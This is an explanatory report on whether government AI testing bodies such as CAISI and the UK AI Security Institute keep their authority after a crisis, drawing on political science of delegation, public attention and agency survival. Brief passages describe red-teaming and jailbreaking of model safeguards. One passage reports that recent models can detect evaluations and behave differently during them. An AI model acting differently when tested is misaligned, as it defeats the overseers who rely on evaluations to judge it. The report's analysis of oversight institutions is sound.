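# Do AI safety bodies keep the authority that governments give them after a crisis?

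## What does it mean to give experts authority after a shock?

After a disaster, a scandal or a sudden technical advance, governments often give people who understand the technology part of the decision about what to do next. They found an agency, widen the powers of an existing one, or promise to follow a panel's findings. Air crashes, drug scandals and bank failures have led to bodies of this kind, and since 2023 advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has too. It is less clear whether the experts keep this authority once the public has lost interest or a new government has taken office.

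A small centre in the US Commerce Department tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, but it is still better known as CAISI. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the centre seems to have tested the newest model from the AI company Anthropic days before the department restricted it on 12 June 2026, and the results seem to have had little influence on that decision. Herrera and Nolan (2026) do not mention CAISI in *The week that changed AI*. They trace the restriction to a telephone call the day before, in which Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary that Amazon's researchers had got round the model's safeguards.

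Officials dispute this account. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a call, S&P Global (2026) reported. When members pressed him on who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Anthropic, an interested party, wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original safeguards and their replacements and found them extraordinarily strong, but it did not say when they tested the originals. If that test came before 12 June, the government acted against its own laboratory's view, at least on the safeguards. If it came later, the finding can only have helped to lift the restriction. An early test seems more likely because Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)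 describes weeks of joint testing with "the US government" before the launch, though it does not name CAISI. The claim that CAISI had little influence therefore rests on one hedged report, and none of these accounts includes what CAISI told the department before the decision.

### Delegation, principals and salience

Political scientists call it delegation when a legislature, minister or president gives a decision, or part of one, to another body. Whoever delegates is the principal, and a principal can take the authority back, in law or in practice. For example, a legislature can repeal the statute that founded an agency, and a minister who set up a unit by memo can close it the same way. CAISI's principals are the president and the commerce secretary. As of June 2026, they had delegated measurement to it but kept the decision for themselves. CAISI sees unreleased models because developers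 agree to show them, so a developer can cut off that access even though it never delegated any authority to CAISI.

Salience is how much attention the public, the press and politicians pay to an issue at a given time. Rough measures include news coverage, polls that ask people to name the country's most important problem, and the number of hearings a parliament holds on the issue. A salient shock is a sudden event that raises salience sharply.

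The event doesn't have to have hurt anyone. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, a model that can find unknown security holes in software and combine them into working attacks. Herrera and Nolan describe panic among foreign governments and businesses over what it might do. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that there may be a quiet period, then another frightening event, then sudden interest in strengthening CAISI.

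### Five steps of technical authority

Technical authority is the power of experts to have their findings count in a public decision. Five degrees of it matter here: the power to be heard, to get access and measure, to publish, to set standards, and to decide or forbid.

The weakest form of authority an expert body can have is a right to be heard. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) convenes advisory committees of outside specialists to discuss a product and give an opinion, but the agency makes the decision. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which compares six arrangements for governing AI, counts these public proceedings among the things that make the FDA's decisions on AI-based medical devices open to challenge. However, the quality of a committee's opinion is limited by the documents it receives, and other people choose most of them.

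A body with the access to inspect and measure can gather its own evidence. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, enter nuclear sites under treaty and compare what they find with what the state has declared. Governments decide how to respond to any discrepancy, but they don't have to rely on the inspected state's word.

Publishing makes the findings available to everyone, not only the principal. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, analyses the damage and shares the data with the public. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) contrasts this routine with the very different state of AI testing. A bad crash result is a problem for the carmaker even if no minister takes an interest, because buyers can see it.

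Setting standards means deciding in advance the measures that others will work to. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, dates from 1901 and keeps America's official time. The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) also credits it with US standards for data encryption, mobile networks and the internet. NIST is not a regulator, and its standards mostly bind only where a law, a contract or a large customer adopts them, so they are weaker than the safety standards the highway agency prescribes for cars.

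The strongest form of authority is the power to decide or forbid. The FDA has this power. It can order labelling changes, issue recalls and withdraw a product's authorisation, and Rost rates its accountability regime for AI devices as strong largely for that reason. The agency employs both the people who assess the evidence and the people who rule on it.

The ordering is rough, and a body need not hold every power below its highest one. The highway agency measures, publishes and sets standards. A regulator may have the power to ban a product but no laboratory to test it in, so it must trust the industry's figures. An inspectorate may have full access but no power to publish what it finds. By June 2026 the American government had split the powers between two offices of one department. The export-control bureau could restrict a model and CAISI could measure it, but no law required the bureau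 to wait for the measurement.

A body's formal authority is what the law or its mandate says it may do, and its actual authority is how far decisions follow its findings. An adviser without any powers has a great deal of actual authority if ministers take the advice nine times in ten, while a regulator with a power to ban has very little if a superior overrules it whenever the stakes are high. Transformer attributes CAISI's weakness to a lack of formal authority, because nobody in the federal government or the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it. This explains how officials could ignore the centre, but not why they would. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) also lacks regulatory powers, yet according to the same article it has more influence across its government.

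Actual authority is also hard to measure. If a minister's decision matches the experts' finding, the minister may have followed them or may have wanted that outcome all along. Experts who know what the minister wants may also adjust a finding to suit before they submit it, and the record will then show full agreement. The informative cases are therefore those in which the minister did not welcome the finding.

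### How to tell whether authority lasts

Durability is how far a body keeps its authority, and the means to exercise it, in the years after the shock. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to put CAISI into statute, made a practical case for durability at a hearing covered by MeriTalk. He said that it is unhealthy for each new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency" and that the work needs a long-term mission. Six signs show how durable a body's authority is.

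| Sign | What to look for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Whether the body, or a clear successor, still operates | A new name can hide continuity, and an old one can hide a change of work |
| Money and staff | Budget after inflation, headcount, whether the top post has a permanent holder | A steady budget buys less each year if the workload grows |
| Mandate | The tasks in the statute, order or founding memo | Tasks can stay on paper after the work on them has stopped |
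| Access | Which sites, data or products the body sees, and how early | Access can narrow to older or less important products |
| Freedom to publish | Whether findings come out, how late, and who clears them | A gap may reflect real security concerns |
| Influence | Whether decisions follow findings, above all unwelcome ones | Agreement may come from experts who tell the principal what it wants to hear |

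The signs near the top are the easiest to check from outside. Anyone can find out whether an agency still exists, and its budget is usually public, but assessing its influence takes interviews, leaked memos or an official inquiry. This skews the evidence, because large statistical studies of agencies tend to count closures, which are on record, and so treat an agency that exists only in name as a survivor.

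Bodies do end up surviving without their authority, mostly because taking it away is easier and less visible than abolishing them. Closing a body created by statute generally takes another statute, and closing even one that a minister created can bring headlines saying the government has stopped worrying. But an official can halt publication with an instruction, leave the director's post empty, hold the budget flat while the work multiplies, or just not invite the body to the meeting. None of this needs a vote, and outsiders may not notice for months. The body's name is still useful to the government, which can point to it whenever someone asks who is looking after the problem. Staff may accept the arrangement too, since a quiet unit that still has access can look better to them than a closed one.

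CAISI lost one of the six signs in this way in June 2026. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story, cites people familiar with the matter who said administration officials had told the centre to stop issuing public reports on the models it assessed. Testing continued inside government. In November, Associated Press found that the centre was still not publishing. Outsiders who cannot read the findings also cannot check whether decisions follow them, which is why the dispute over what CAISI contributed to the June restriction is hard to settle.

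### What AI safety bodies do, and where they came from

An AI safety body is a public body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities or failures, or supervises their developers. The testing consists mainly of model evaluations, in which evaluators set a model tasks, record what it does and score the results against a fixed measure. Some evaluations test capability, such as whether the model can find and exploit a software flaw or give real help to someone building a chemical weapon. Others test the safeguards that a developer has put around a model, with testers trying every trick they can think of to get a forbidden answer. Practitioners call this red-teaming, and they call a trick that works a jailbreak. Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI early versions of the filters that guard its models, and the two bodies' testers found a range of weaknesses before and after release. The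 methods are still immature. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told Associated Press that a test of an AI agent, a program that carries out many steps by itself, can show that the agent booked a flight correctly but miss a huge mistake it made along the way. A more awkward problem, raised by Rost, is that recent models can detect an evaluation and behave differently during it.

Evaluators in the United States and Britain get to see unreleased models through voluntary agreements with the developers. By May 2026 five leading American companies had such agreements with CAISI, and the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Much of the evaluators' other work is research, a good deal of it on how to test models at all. CAISI's official tasks also include helping industry write voluntary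 standards, assessing foreign systems, and working with the defence and intelligence agencies on evaluation methods, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. Of the five steps, these tasks cover measurement and part of setting standards, but they don't include any power to forbid.

The first two of these bodies date from November 2023. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute around the international AI safety summit it hosted at Bletchley Park, forming it from a taskforce the government had set up earlier that year. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) recounts that NIST set up the US AI Safety Institute after a directive from President Joe Biden on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The shock behind both institutes was a new capability rather than an accident. ChatGPT had appeared a year before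 and shown millions of people what language models could do. The National lists the American worries of the time as disruption to jobs, theft of intellectual property, misinformation and national security, and the founders had not settled how many of these "safety" would cover. Serena Oduro, a policy manager at the research institute Data & Society, attended the November workshop at which NIST began to assemble the institute. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025) recalls asking for concerns such as bias and discrimination to run through every working group; instead, the proposed group on society and technology became one on safety and security. Neither institute was established by statute, so a later minister or president could change its tasks without the legislature's approval.

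## Why do governments defer to experts after a shock, and why might they stop?

The two AI safety institutes of 2023 appeared while the press was still covering ChatGPT heavily, and political scientists have studied this kind of timing since the 1970s. Most of their theories explain how a problem gets onto the government's agenda, and fewer deal with what happens to the new agencies after it drops off.

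### How attention rises and falls

The best-known account of public attention is *Up and down with ecology* (1972), by the economist Anthony Downs. He argued that Americans rarely concentrate on one domestic problem for long, even if it is important and unsolved. He called this pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages. In the first, specialists know about the problem but the public doesn't. A crisis then alarms the public and makes people enthusiastic about solving the problem. In the third stage people realise what a solution would cost, and in the fourth they gradually lose interest. In the fifth, the problem enters "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest" (Downs, quoted by Matthew Cahn).

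Downs wrote more about the public than about government. Peters and Hogwood noted in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) that he left it unclear whether people discover the costs before or after the government acts. The order matters because an agency created during the period of enthusiasm has staff, a budget and often a clientele by the time interest falls, and it won't close by itself.

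Peters and Hogwood coded 2,071 changes in the organisation of the US federal government between March 1933 and July 1982, classing each as the creation of a body, its replacement by another with similar tasks, or its abolition without a successor. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas (defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transport), activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. Housing, which peaked in the 1940s, had no such rise. Most bodies that disappeared were replaced, with an implied 973 replacements and about 310 abolitions. In commerce, replacements rose from 38 percent of all changes in the 1930s, when the New Deal created many new organisations, to 76 percent in the 1940s.

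Peters and Hogwood also compared these peaks with Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve policy areas, organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern, and in four it peaked in the decade after. This fits the idea that governments respond to attention, but decades are a coarse measure, and the method can't show how much authority a successor inherits. They admit that an organisation can change its policy completely without changing its structure, and can change its structure completely without changing its policy. Under their coding, the change from the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI might count as a replacement or not be recorded at all. Either way, the data wouldn't show whether the centre may still publish its findings.

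Many surges of attention produce no new body. The political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation in a 1984 book on how governments set their agendas. As the newsletter The Option Space summarises it, major change becomes possible when a problem that nobody can deny coincides with a worked-out solution and a favourable political mood. Kingdon called these brief openings policy windows. Someone still has to use them, and he gave the name policy entrepreneurs to people who wait with a proposal ready. The Option Space applies the idea to ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in two months. While the window was open, researchers published open letters about AI risk, European legislators amended the EU's AI Act, and several countries set up safety institutes. The window closed without any binding international agreement.

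Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied the events that open such windows and called them focusing events. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues from the London institute Chatham House, draws on his work and describes these events as rare, highly visible shocks that concentrate harm, hold people's attention and break down barriers to action. In a 1998 article, Birkland added that interest groups fight over what such an event means. Some try to present it as a symptom of a wider problem and others as a one-off, and a regulator's future can depend on which interpretation wins.

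Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones dealt more directly with what remains after the attention fades. Their theory of punctuated equilibrium holds that public policy stays stable for long periods and then changes in bursts. *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* attributes the stable periods to negative feedback, which counteracts change. If an agency strays too far from what Congress wants, Congress reins it in, and if a decision favours one interest group too much, its rivals mobilise. The bursts come from positive feedback, in which each change makes the next one easier for a while. Leaders talk about a problem because the public is worried, and the public worries more because leaders talk about it.

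During these bursts governments create new institutions or rebuild old ones, which then run for years under negative feedback. This is the strongest theoretical reason to expect an expert body to outlive the panic that produced it. But Baumgartner and Jones say that bursts of attention can also destroy institutions, so a body that gained from one burst may not survive the next.

### Why politicians hand over decisions

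Attention to a crisis can explain when a government acts, but not why it lets someone else decide. Political scientists usually give three reasons for delegating: politicians lack expertise, they want to shift blame, or they want to make it harder for themselves to give in to temptation later.

Legislators' ignorance is most obvious in an emergency. *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, by the law professors Posner and Vermeule, compares how Congress reacted to the attacks of September 2001 and to the financial crisis of 2008. In 2001 it authorised military force a week after the attacks and passed the Patriot Act, with new counterterrorism powers, the following month. In 2008 it gave the Treasury secretary wide discretion to spend about $700 billion on mortgage-related assets. Posner and Vermeule argue that legislators had no real alternative either time, because the public was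 demanding fast action, nobody knew how bad things were, and members of Congress knew how little they understood.

"No real alternative" is probably too strong, because legislators seem to have had some choice about the terms of delegation, though little about whether to delegate. Congress cut back what the president asked for in 2001, and the House of Representatives rejected the 2008 plan before Congress passed a version with added oversight. The two cases are imperfect models for an AI safety body, because Congress gave most of the new power to the president and a cabinet secretary rather than to specialists whose findings those officials might not welcome.

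After the September 11 attacks, the courts said almost nothing about counterterrorism policy until 2004. By 2006 there had been no new attack on American soil, and the administration had lost credibility over Iraq, the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib and Hurricane Katrina. The Supreme Court then ruled against its military commissions, and in 2008 against a statute that denied detainees at Guantánamo Bay the right to challenge their detention in court. Neither ruling ordered anyone's release. Emergency authority therefore shrank only partly as fear faded. Because the administration's reputation collapsed over the same years, we can't tell how much of the change was due to fading fear alone.

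If governments defer to experts because ministers don't understand a technology, the experts should keep their authority until ministers do understand it. This favours AI experts, because the technology changes every few months and ministers who have understood one generation of models soon face another. However, ministers can also get their information elsewhere, for example from the companies that build the models.

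The second motive is to avoid blame, which has less to do with what experts know. Kent Weaver argued in a 1986 article that voters punish losses more than they reward gains of the same size, so politicians often care more about avoiding blame than winning credit. A minister who expects a decision to anger people can let a panel of experts make it and say afterwards that the panel decided. The minister will want the decision back if it turns out to be popular, or if voters blame the government anyway. Blame avoidance also helps explain why governments keep bodies they no longer listen to.

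The third motive is credible commitment, which means binding yourself now so that others will believe a promise you'll later be tempted to break. Economists developed the idea to explain independent central banks, starting from a 1977 paper by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. Suppose a government promises low inflation. If workers and firms believe it and agree modest wages, the government can increase employment by letting prices rise a little faster than it promised. Workers and firms can foresee this, so they agree higher wages from the start. The government does better if it gives control of interest rates to a central bank it cannot easily instruct.

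A government that promises after a scare to keep dangerous AI models off the market will be tempted to make an exception once a domestic company has a model ready to launch and a foreign rival is close behind. Handing the decision to a testing body makes the promise believable only if the government can't easily take that decision back. The AI safety institutes set up in 2023 had no statute and no power to forbid anything, so their founders can hardly have meant them as this kind of commitment. A better explanation is that governments didn't know what the new models could do and wanted people who could tell them.

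### What happens when attention fades

Theories of delegation and attention lead to opposite expectations about the quiet years after a crisis, when the public has stopped watching. Some writers expect a safety body to lose authority in those years because its opponents are still watching, which this report calls the erosion prediction. Others expect politicians to leave the body alone, which the report calls the shelter prediction.

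The argument that authority granted after a crisis erodes comes from *Reforms at Risk*, by the political scientist Eric Patashnik (2008). The book follows major American reforms after they became law, including tax reform, airline deregulation, emissions trading and changes to farm subsidies, and asks why some lasted while politicians quietly reversed others. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Patashnik said that the groups that lost the vote keep fighting in the courts, in the agencies that write the detailed rules and in later Congresses, while the majority that passed the law eventually loses power.

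Under Patashnik's theory, reforms are also most likely to run into trouble when their benefits are spread thinly over many people while their losses are large, immediate and concentrated on a few. His example is public health rules that slightly reduce the spread of disease. They may do a great deal of good, but it is hard to build a coalition around them because hardly anyone can see the benefit in daily life. AI testing has the same weakness. Everyone gains when a dangerous model stays off the market, but nobody can point to the attack that was prevented, while a developer knows exactly what it loses when its launch is delayed by three months.

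For example, the Affordable Care Act, the American health reform of 2010, survived ten years of attacks but lost several parts that economists considered essential for controlling costs. One was the Independent Payment Advisory Board, a panel of experts whose proposals for saving money in Medicare, the public health programme for older people, would take effect unless Congress stopped them. No president ever appointed a member, and Congress abolished the board in 2018. The parts that visibly benefited millions of people, such as the ban on insurers charging more for existing illnesses, remained.

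According to this theory, reforms last when they create groups that will defend them. Companies make investments that only pay off if the policy continues, beneficiaries organise, and the alliance of interests behind the previous policy breaks up. Expert bodies may benefit less from this process. Two of Patashnik's cases, airline deregulation and emissions trading, relied on markets to make the change hard to reverse, and a laboratory that tests other people's products doesn't automatically create a new market. Airline deregulation also ended with the abolition of the airlines' economic regulator.

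John Coffee, a professor of securities law at Columbia University, described the same mechanism in finance in a 2012 article and called it the regulatory sine curve. Investors are numerous and badly organised, so in normal times banks and other financial firms have more influence over the rules. A crash angers investors enough for politicians to take up their cause, and Congress passes a strict law. As markets recover, investors lose interest, while the industry's lobbyists keep working and win delays, exemptions and smaller budgets for the regulators until the next crash starts the process again. Unlike simple decay, Coffee's theory predicts that the authority will return, although possibly only after the disaster it should have prevented.

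The shelter prediction is that an expert body's authority should be safest when the public pays little attention to its work. Ministers have limited time, and they gain little by overruling a technical finding that no voter has heard of. They also take the blame if the experts turn out to be right. When the issue is prominent in the news, a minister gains from being seen to take charge. Stephane Lavertu writes in *Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion* (2013) that political scientists widely agree that elected officials interfere more in agencies' decisions when an issue is salient.

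Lavertu tested whether an issue's salience predicts how much discretion a law gives to the executive, using statutes that Congress enacted from 1947 to 1992 and Gallup's question about the most important problem. Salience at the time a law passed had little or no predictive power once he accounted for long-run salience. On issues that the public often ranked first, Congress delegated less discretion and gave the work to agencies that were more insulated from politicians. He argues that legislators expect future attention to these issues and see it as a threat to what they have just enacted. This supports the idea that salience endangers delegated authority, but only indirectly, because the study concerns how Congress designs agencies and not whether their authority survives.

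In a 1986 article, William Gormley added a second variable, the technical complexity of the issue. Politicians and citizens' groups are most active on issues that are salient and easy to understand. If an issue is complex and few people care about it, senior officials and business settle it between them. Gormley agreed that politicians stay away from such issues, but he did not assume that experts would then be free to follow the evidence.

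Pepper Culpepper concluded in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business has the most influence on issues that voters pay little attention to. He studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Corporate managers usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party was in power, because voters didn't care about takeovers and politicians relied on managers' knowledge of the subject. Much of the work took place in informal committees where business representatives held many of the seats. Managers did worse on executive pay, an issue that angered the public.

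Under quiet politics, no minister attacks an expert body and nobody cuts its budget, but it depends more and more on the industry for data, staff and its sense of which questions are reasonable. Neither of the rival predictions captures this result, in which the body survives but becomes less independent. AI evaluators are particularly vulnerable because they see unreleased models only if the developers agree. A company that refused access while the press was paying attention would have to explain itself, but once attention faded it could send the model later and with fewer technical details.

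### What would tell the predictions apart

Timing gives the clearest test of the three accounts. Researchers would need a monthly or yearly measure of salience and a record of the dates when a body lost money, access, powers or the freedom to publish. They could then see whether the losses happen when salience is low or high. Finding a weakened body ten years after a crisis would not be enough, since all three accounts allow for that.

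| Account | While the issue is quiet | When attention returns |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion (Patashnik, Coffee) | Industry wins cuts, delays and exemptions | Politicians restore or extend the body's authority |
| Shelter (Lavertu, Gormley) | Budget and powers hold, and decisions follow the findings | Politicians overrule the body, silence it or take over its decisions |
| Quiet politics (Culpepper) | Budget and powers hold, but unwelcome findings about the industry become rare | Business loses influence, and the body can act against it if the expertise is still there |

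Comparing bodies would also help distinguish erosion from shelter. If erosion is the main process, a regulator that can stop a product should lose more authority in quiet years than an institute that only measures, because the regulator costs the industry more. The shelter prediction gives no reason to expect that difference.

Changes of government make both tests harder. A new president may weaken a body because a rival founded it, regardless of public attention. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that later Congresses are more likely to repeal laws that one party passed alone, regardless of the size of the majority. The US AI Safety Institute lost "safety" from its name and part of its original purpose months after a new administration took office in 2025, so partisanship explains that change at least as well as fading attention does.

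CAISI's loss of the freedom to publish looks more like the reverse of the shelter prediction. CAISI lost that freedom in June 2026, two months after Mythos alarmed governments and in the same month that the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest model. Interest in the centre's work had probably never been higher. One case proves little, and officials may have had genuine security reasons, but this one doesn't fit the idea that experts are at risk only after everyone stops paying attention.

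### Waiting for an AI crisis

Writers on AI policy have drawn opposite conclusions from these theories. The Chatham House paper treats a crisis as the best available chance for international rules. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that governments can't agree on binding rules now because the United States and China want to stay ahead, other countries want access to the technology, and companies hold most of the knowledge. A disaster could make inaction worse for governments than cooperation. They stress that the opportunity would be brief and that authority would be concentrated only temporarily, so preparation has to happen before the crisis.

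This argument draws on three cases. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments relied on central banks, finance ministries and other existing institutions, and the Financial Stability Board they created is still important almost twenty years later. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new, but it had enough technical credibility to coordinate the response. COVID-19 is the counter-example. Governments disagreed about the origin of the virus, politicians made expertise partisan, and one of the worst crises in decades left few lasting international institutions.

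Wilkinson and colleagues want AI safety institutes to have formal roles in a crisis, with matching funding and staff close to the centres of political power. They also want governments to define in advance the conditions that would activate emergency powers. The paper is more convincing on preparation than on durability. Its conditions for success come from the three very different crises that the team chose to study, so they still need to be tested on other cases.

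The Option Space provides a partial test, which supports a more sceptical view of crises. After the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, states agreed two binding conventions within five months, because radiation had crossed borders and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts, the lawyers and the Soviet Union as a member. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island changed American regulation but produced no treaty. The 2011 Fukushima accident had the same official severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan. A severe shock is therefore not enough to produce a binding agreement, even in a field with a strong international agency.

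If the shelter prediction is right, an institute with a crisis mandate would have the most authority just when a president or prime minister most wants to decide personally. Placing its staff near the centre of power would get them heard sooner, but would also make them easier to overrule. The best defence of the Chatham House proposal is that institutes without a crisis role can be overruled too, and have even less to rely on. If the trigger were written down in advance, a politician who ignored the experts would at least have to do so openly.

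Anton Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, thinks that AI policy groups rely far too much on a future shock, for four reasons. The shock may never come, because safeguards stop the small disasters, near misses don't make headlines, and job losses build up too slowly for any month to stand out. It may come without anyone noticing that AI was involved. After a cyberattack, people first see the power cuts, and investigators work out much later how the attackers got so good. The shock may be about something else, such as a deepfake that upsets an election, in which case politicians will turn to other experts. And the first shock may be the only one that counts, because by the second the parties will have taken their positions and the laws will have been passed.

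In 2026, Mythos alarmed governments before it had caused any known disaster, and nobody had to work out whether AI was involved because the developer had announced what the model could do. Near misses and demonstrations can evidently attract more attention than Leicht expected, at least when a leading company publicises them. His argument still holds for harms that build up slowly or whose cause is hard to trace.

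The claim that only the first shock counts is also too strong. After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry set up an institute in which plant operators inspected one another. It had no international equivalent until Chernobyl, when operators around the world copied the model. Leicht is right, though, that the first shock limits what is available later. When Mythos appeared, the American government already had a testing centre, but it still had the voluntary access and no legal powers that its founders had settled on after ChatGPT.

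## How often do public bodies survive, and what predicts it?

Political scientists long assumed that governments almost never close an agency, but much of their evidence came from a study that undercounted closures. Herbert Kaufman reported in 1976 that only 27 of the 421 agencies he had examined in American executive departments had closed. He looked only at agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, so he missed those that opened and closed in between, and his sample contained too many long-lived ones. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) avoided this problem by following agencies from their founding.

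### How many agencies close

Lewis used the US government's official handbook to list the federal agencies founded between 1946 and 1997. Of the 426 on his list, 251 (59 percent) had closed by the end of 1997, though he mistakenly gives the share as 62 percent. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) gives 59 percent for almost the same list.

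Lewis counted an agency as closed if the government ended all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. An agency that only changed its name, or moved whole into a larger one, counted as a survivor. Many of the closures were therefore reorganisations in which staff and some tasks continued elsewhere. Under Lewis's rule, the US AI Safety Institute did not close in 2025, because it stayed inside NIST.

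An AI testing institute probably would not have been on Lewis's list of agencies. He left out bodies that only give advice, research institutions such as the National Institute of Mental Health, and offices too small for the handbook. He did include a few expert bodies, such as the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science from 1972 to 1995. But most of his agencies ran programmes or enforced rules, so his results apply to an AI testing institute only by analogy.

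Researchers compare agencies of different ages using the hazard rate, which is the chance that an agency existing at the start of a year closes during that year. Lewis's agencies existed for a total of 6,550 years, including 23 for the Office of Technology Assessment. Dividing 251 closures by 6,550 gives an average hazard of about 3.8 percent a year. If the hazard never changed, an agency would have a 96.2 percent chance of surviving any one year and about a 68 percent chance of surviving ten (0.962 to the tenth power). About 46 percent of agencies would survive twenty years, and 14 percent would survive fifty.

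### New presidents and old agencies

Lewis tested whether agencies close because their opponents come to power. He used a Cox model, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the hazard without assuming how the hazard changes with age. The hazard was about 67 percent higher when the president came from a different party than the president in office when the agency was founded, enough to raise a risk of 3 percent a year to 5 percent. A change of party in the House of Representatives made little difference by itself. When one party held both the presidency and Congress, the hazard was about twice as high as under divided government, because nobody with a veto was left to defend the agency.

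Agencies were most at risk of termination when they were created under a unified government of one party and later faced a unified government of the other. Lewis estimates that this combination raised the hazard by 236 percent. That figure includes the effect of unified government itself, which raises the hazard even when the founders' own party is in charge. A comparison of two unified governments is more informative, and Lewis's published coefficients imply that the hazard was about 2.8 times as high under the opposing party as under the founders' party.

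The US AI Safety Institute went through a milder version of this. It began in November 2023 under a Democratic president and a Republican House, and from January 2025 Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress. If Lewis's estimates carried over, the change in the president's party and the end of divided government would together have multiplied the institute's hazard of termination by about 2.6. Even with that increase, most agencies in this position survive any given year.

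Political opposition is hard to separate from poor performance, because the parties disagree about what counts as a failure and what to do about it. In the early 1950s, Congress found that outsiders had influenced loans made by the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender. Democrats wanted to put it under a single administrator, and Republicans wanted to abolish it.

Agencies can also make enemies by doing good work. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics annoyed members of Congress with unwelcome forecasts of cotton prices, and Southern conservatives objected to how one of its Mississippi surveys dealt with race. After Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, his agriculture secretary closed the bureau and divided its work between two other agencies. The bureau was too old to be in Lewis's data, but it resembles an AI testing institute more than most agencies in the data do,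 because its main product was findings.

### How the risk changes with age

The calculation above wrongly assumed, for convenience, that a body's risk of ending stays the same as it ages. Anthony Downs, who described the issue-attention cycle, argued in a 1967 book that older bureaus are more likely to survive because they have built ties with the groups they serve. Theories of agency design imply that older agencies are less likely to survive, because the coalition that founds an agency protects it well at first but less well as the coalition breaks up.

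Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, proposed that an agency's risk of being closed rises with age and then falls. In their model, a politician founds an agency without knowing whether it will be competent or loyal, and learns about it only from rare events such as a scandal or a visible failure. Closing an agency is expensive and practically irreversible, so after one early failure it makes sense for the politician to wait and see whether more follow. Few agencies fail often enough in their first years to be worth closing. Later, the bad ones accumulate failures and politicians close them. The others look more reliable with each year without a failure, and some never become worth closing.

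Carpenter and Lewis tested this on a cleaned version of Lewis's data after removing temporary agencies, which left 398 agencies and 227 closures. The risk of closure did rise and then fall as agencies aged, but the timing of the peak is uncertain. A simple plot of the data puts it at about five years. When they estimated the risk separately for each year of age, it was about equally high in years two and five. They give the peak as five years in their abstract and twelve in their conclusion.

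The fall in the hazard is also better established than the rise. In the year-by-year estimates, the hazard is clearly higher in year five than in several later years, but its difference from year one is only just significant at the 10 percent level. The fall could also reflect differences between agencies rather than learning by politicians. If some agencies are fragile from the start and close first, the average risk among the rest will fall even if no agency becomes safer. In his 2004 article, Lewis tested for hidden differences of this kind and found no clear sign of them.

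The closure of Britain's first lottery regulator fits this model but could also have another explanation. Parliament created the Office of the National Lottery in 1993. A parliamentary committee criticised its director-general in 1997, and he resigned in early 1998 after a libel case between two of the original bidders for the lottery licence. In April 1998 the government announced that a new commission would replace the office. Politicians may have closed the office because they had learned that it worked badly, but a Labour government had also recently replaced the Conservatives who founded it.

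The AI safety institutes that date from November 2023 are now about three years old. If they follow the pattern of American agencies, they are at or near the age when they are most likely to be abolished, and any that reach fifteen will face a considerably lower risk than they do today.

Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies are less likely to be closed when the government is short of money, even though politicians usually say that they close agencies to save money. Closing an agency costs money in the short run, for severance pay, for moving its work elsewhere and for buying off its supporters. When Republicans tried to abolish the Department of Energy in 1996, its secretary cited a congressional estimate that an earlier plan to do so would have saved only $3.5 million, because most of its programmes would have continued under other departments.

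The estimates imply that when the deficit was about $100 billion larger, in 1995 dollars, an agency's risk of being closed was roughly a third lower. This result is fragile. Governments with a surplus may close small agencies to merge them into bigger ones, and when Carpenter and Lewis allowed for the number of new agencies founded each year, the effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant in one of their three models. Divided government, which makes any agreement harder to reach, also lowered the risk of closure.

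### Protection by design

A new majority that can close an agency can also repeal the rules meant to protect it. Lewis therefore asked in his 2004 article whether features that limit the president's control over an agency help it survive. He estimated how likely agencies with and without these features were to last fifty years.

| Feature of the agency | Estimated chance of lasting fifty years | Reason for caution |
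|---|---|---|
| Bypasses the normal review of its budget by the president's staff | About 60 percent, against 20 percent without | Only 39 agencies, many of them government corporations or congressional bodies |
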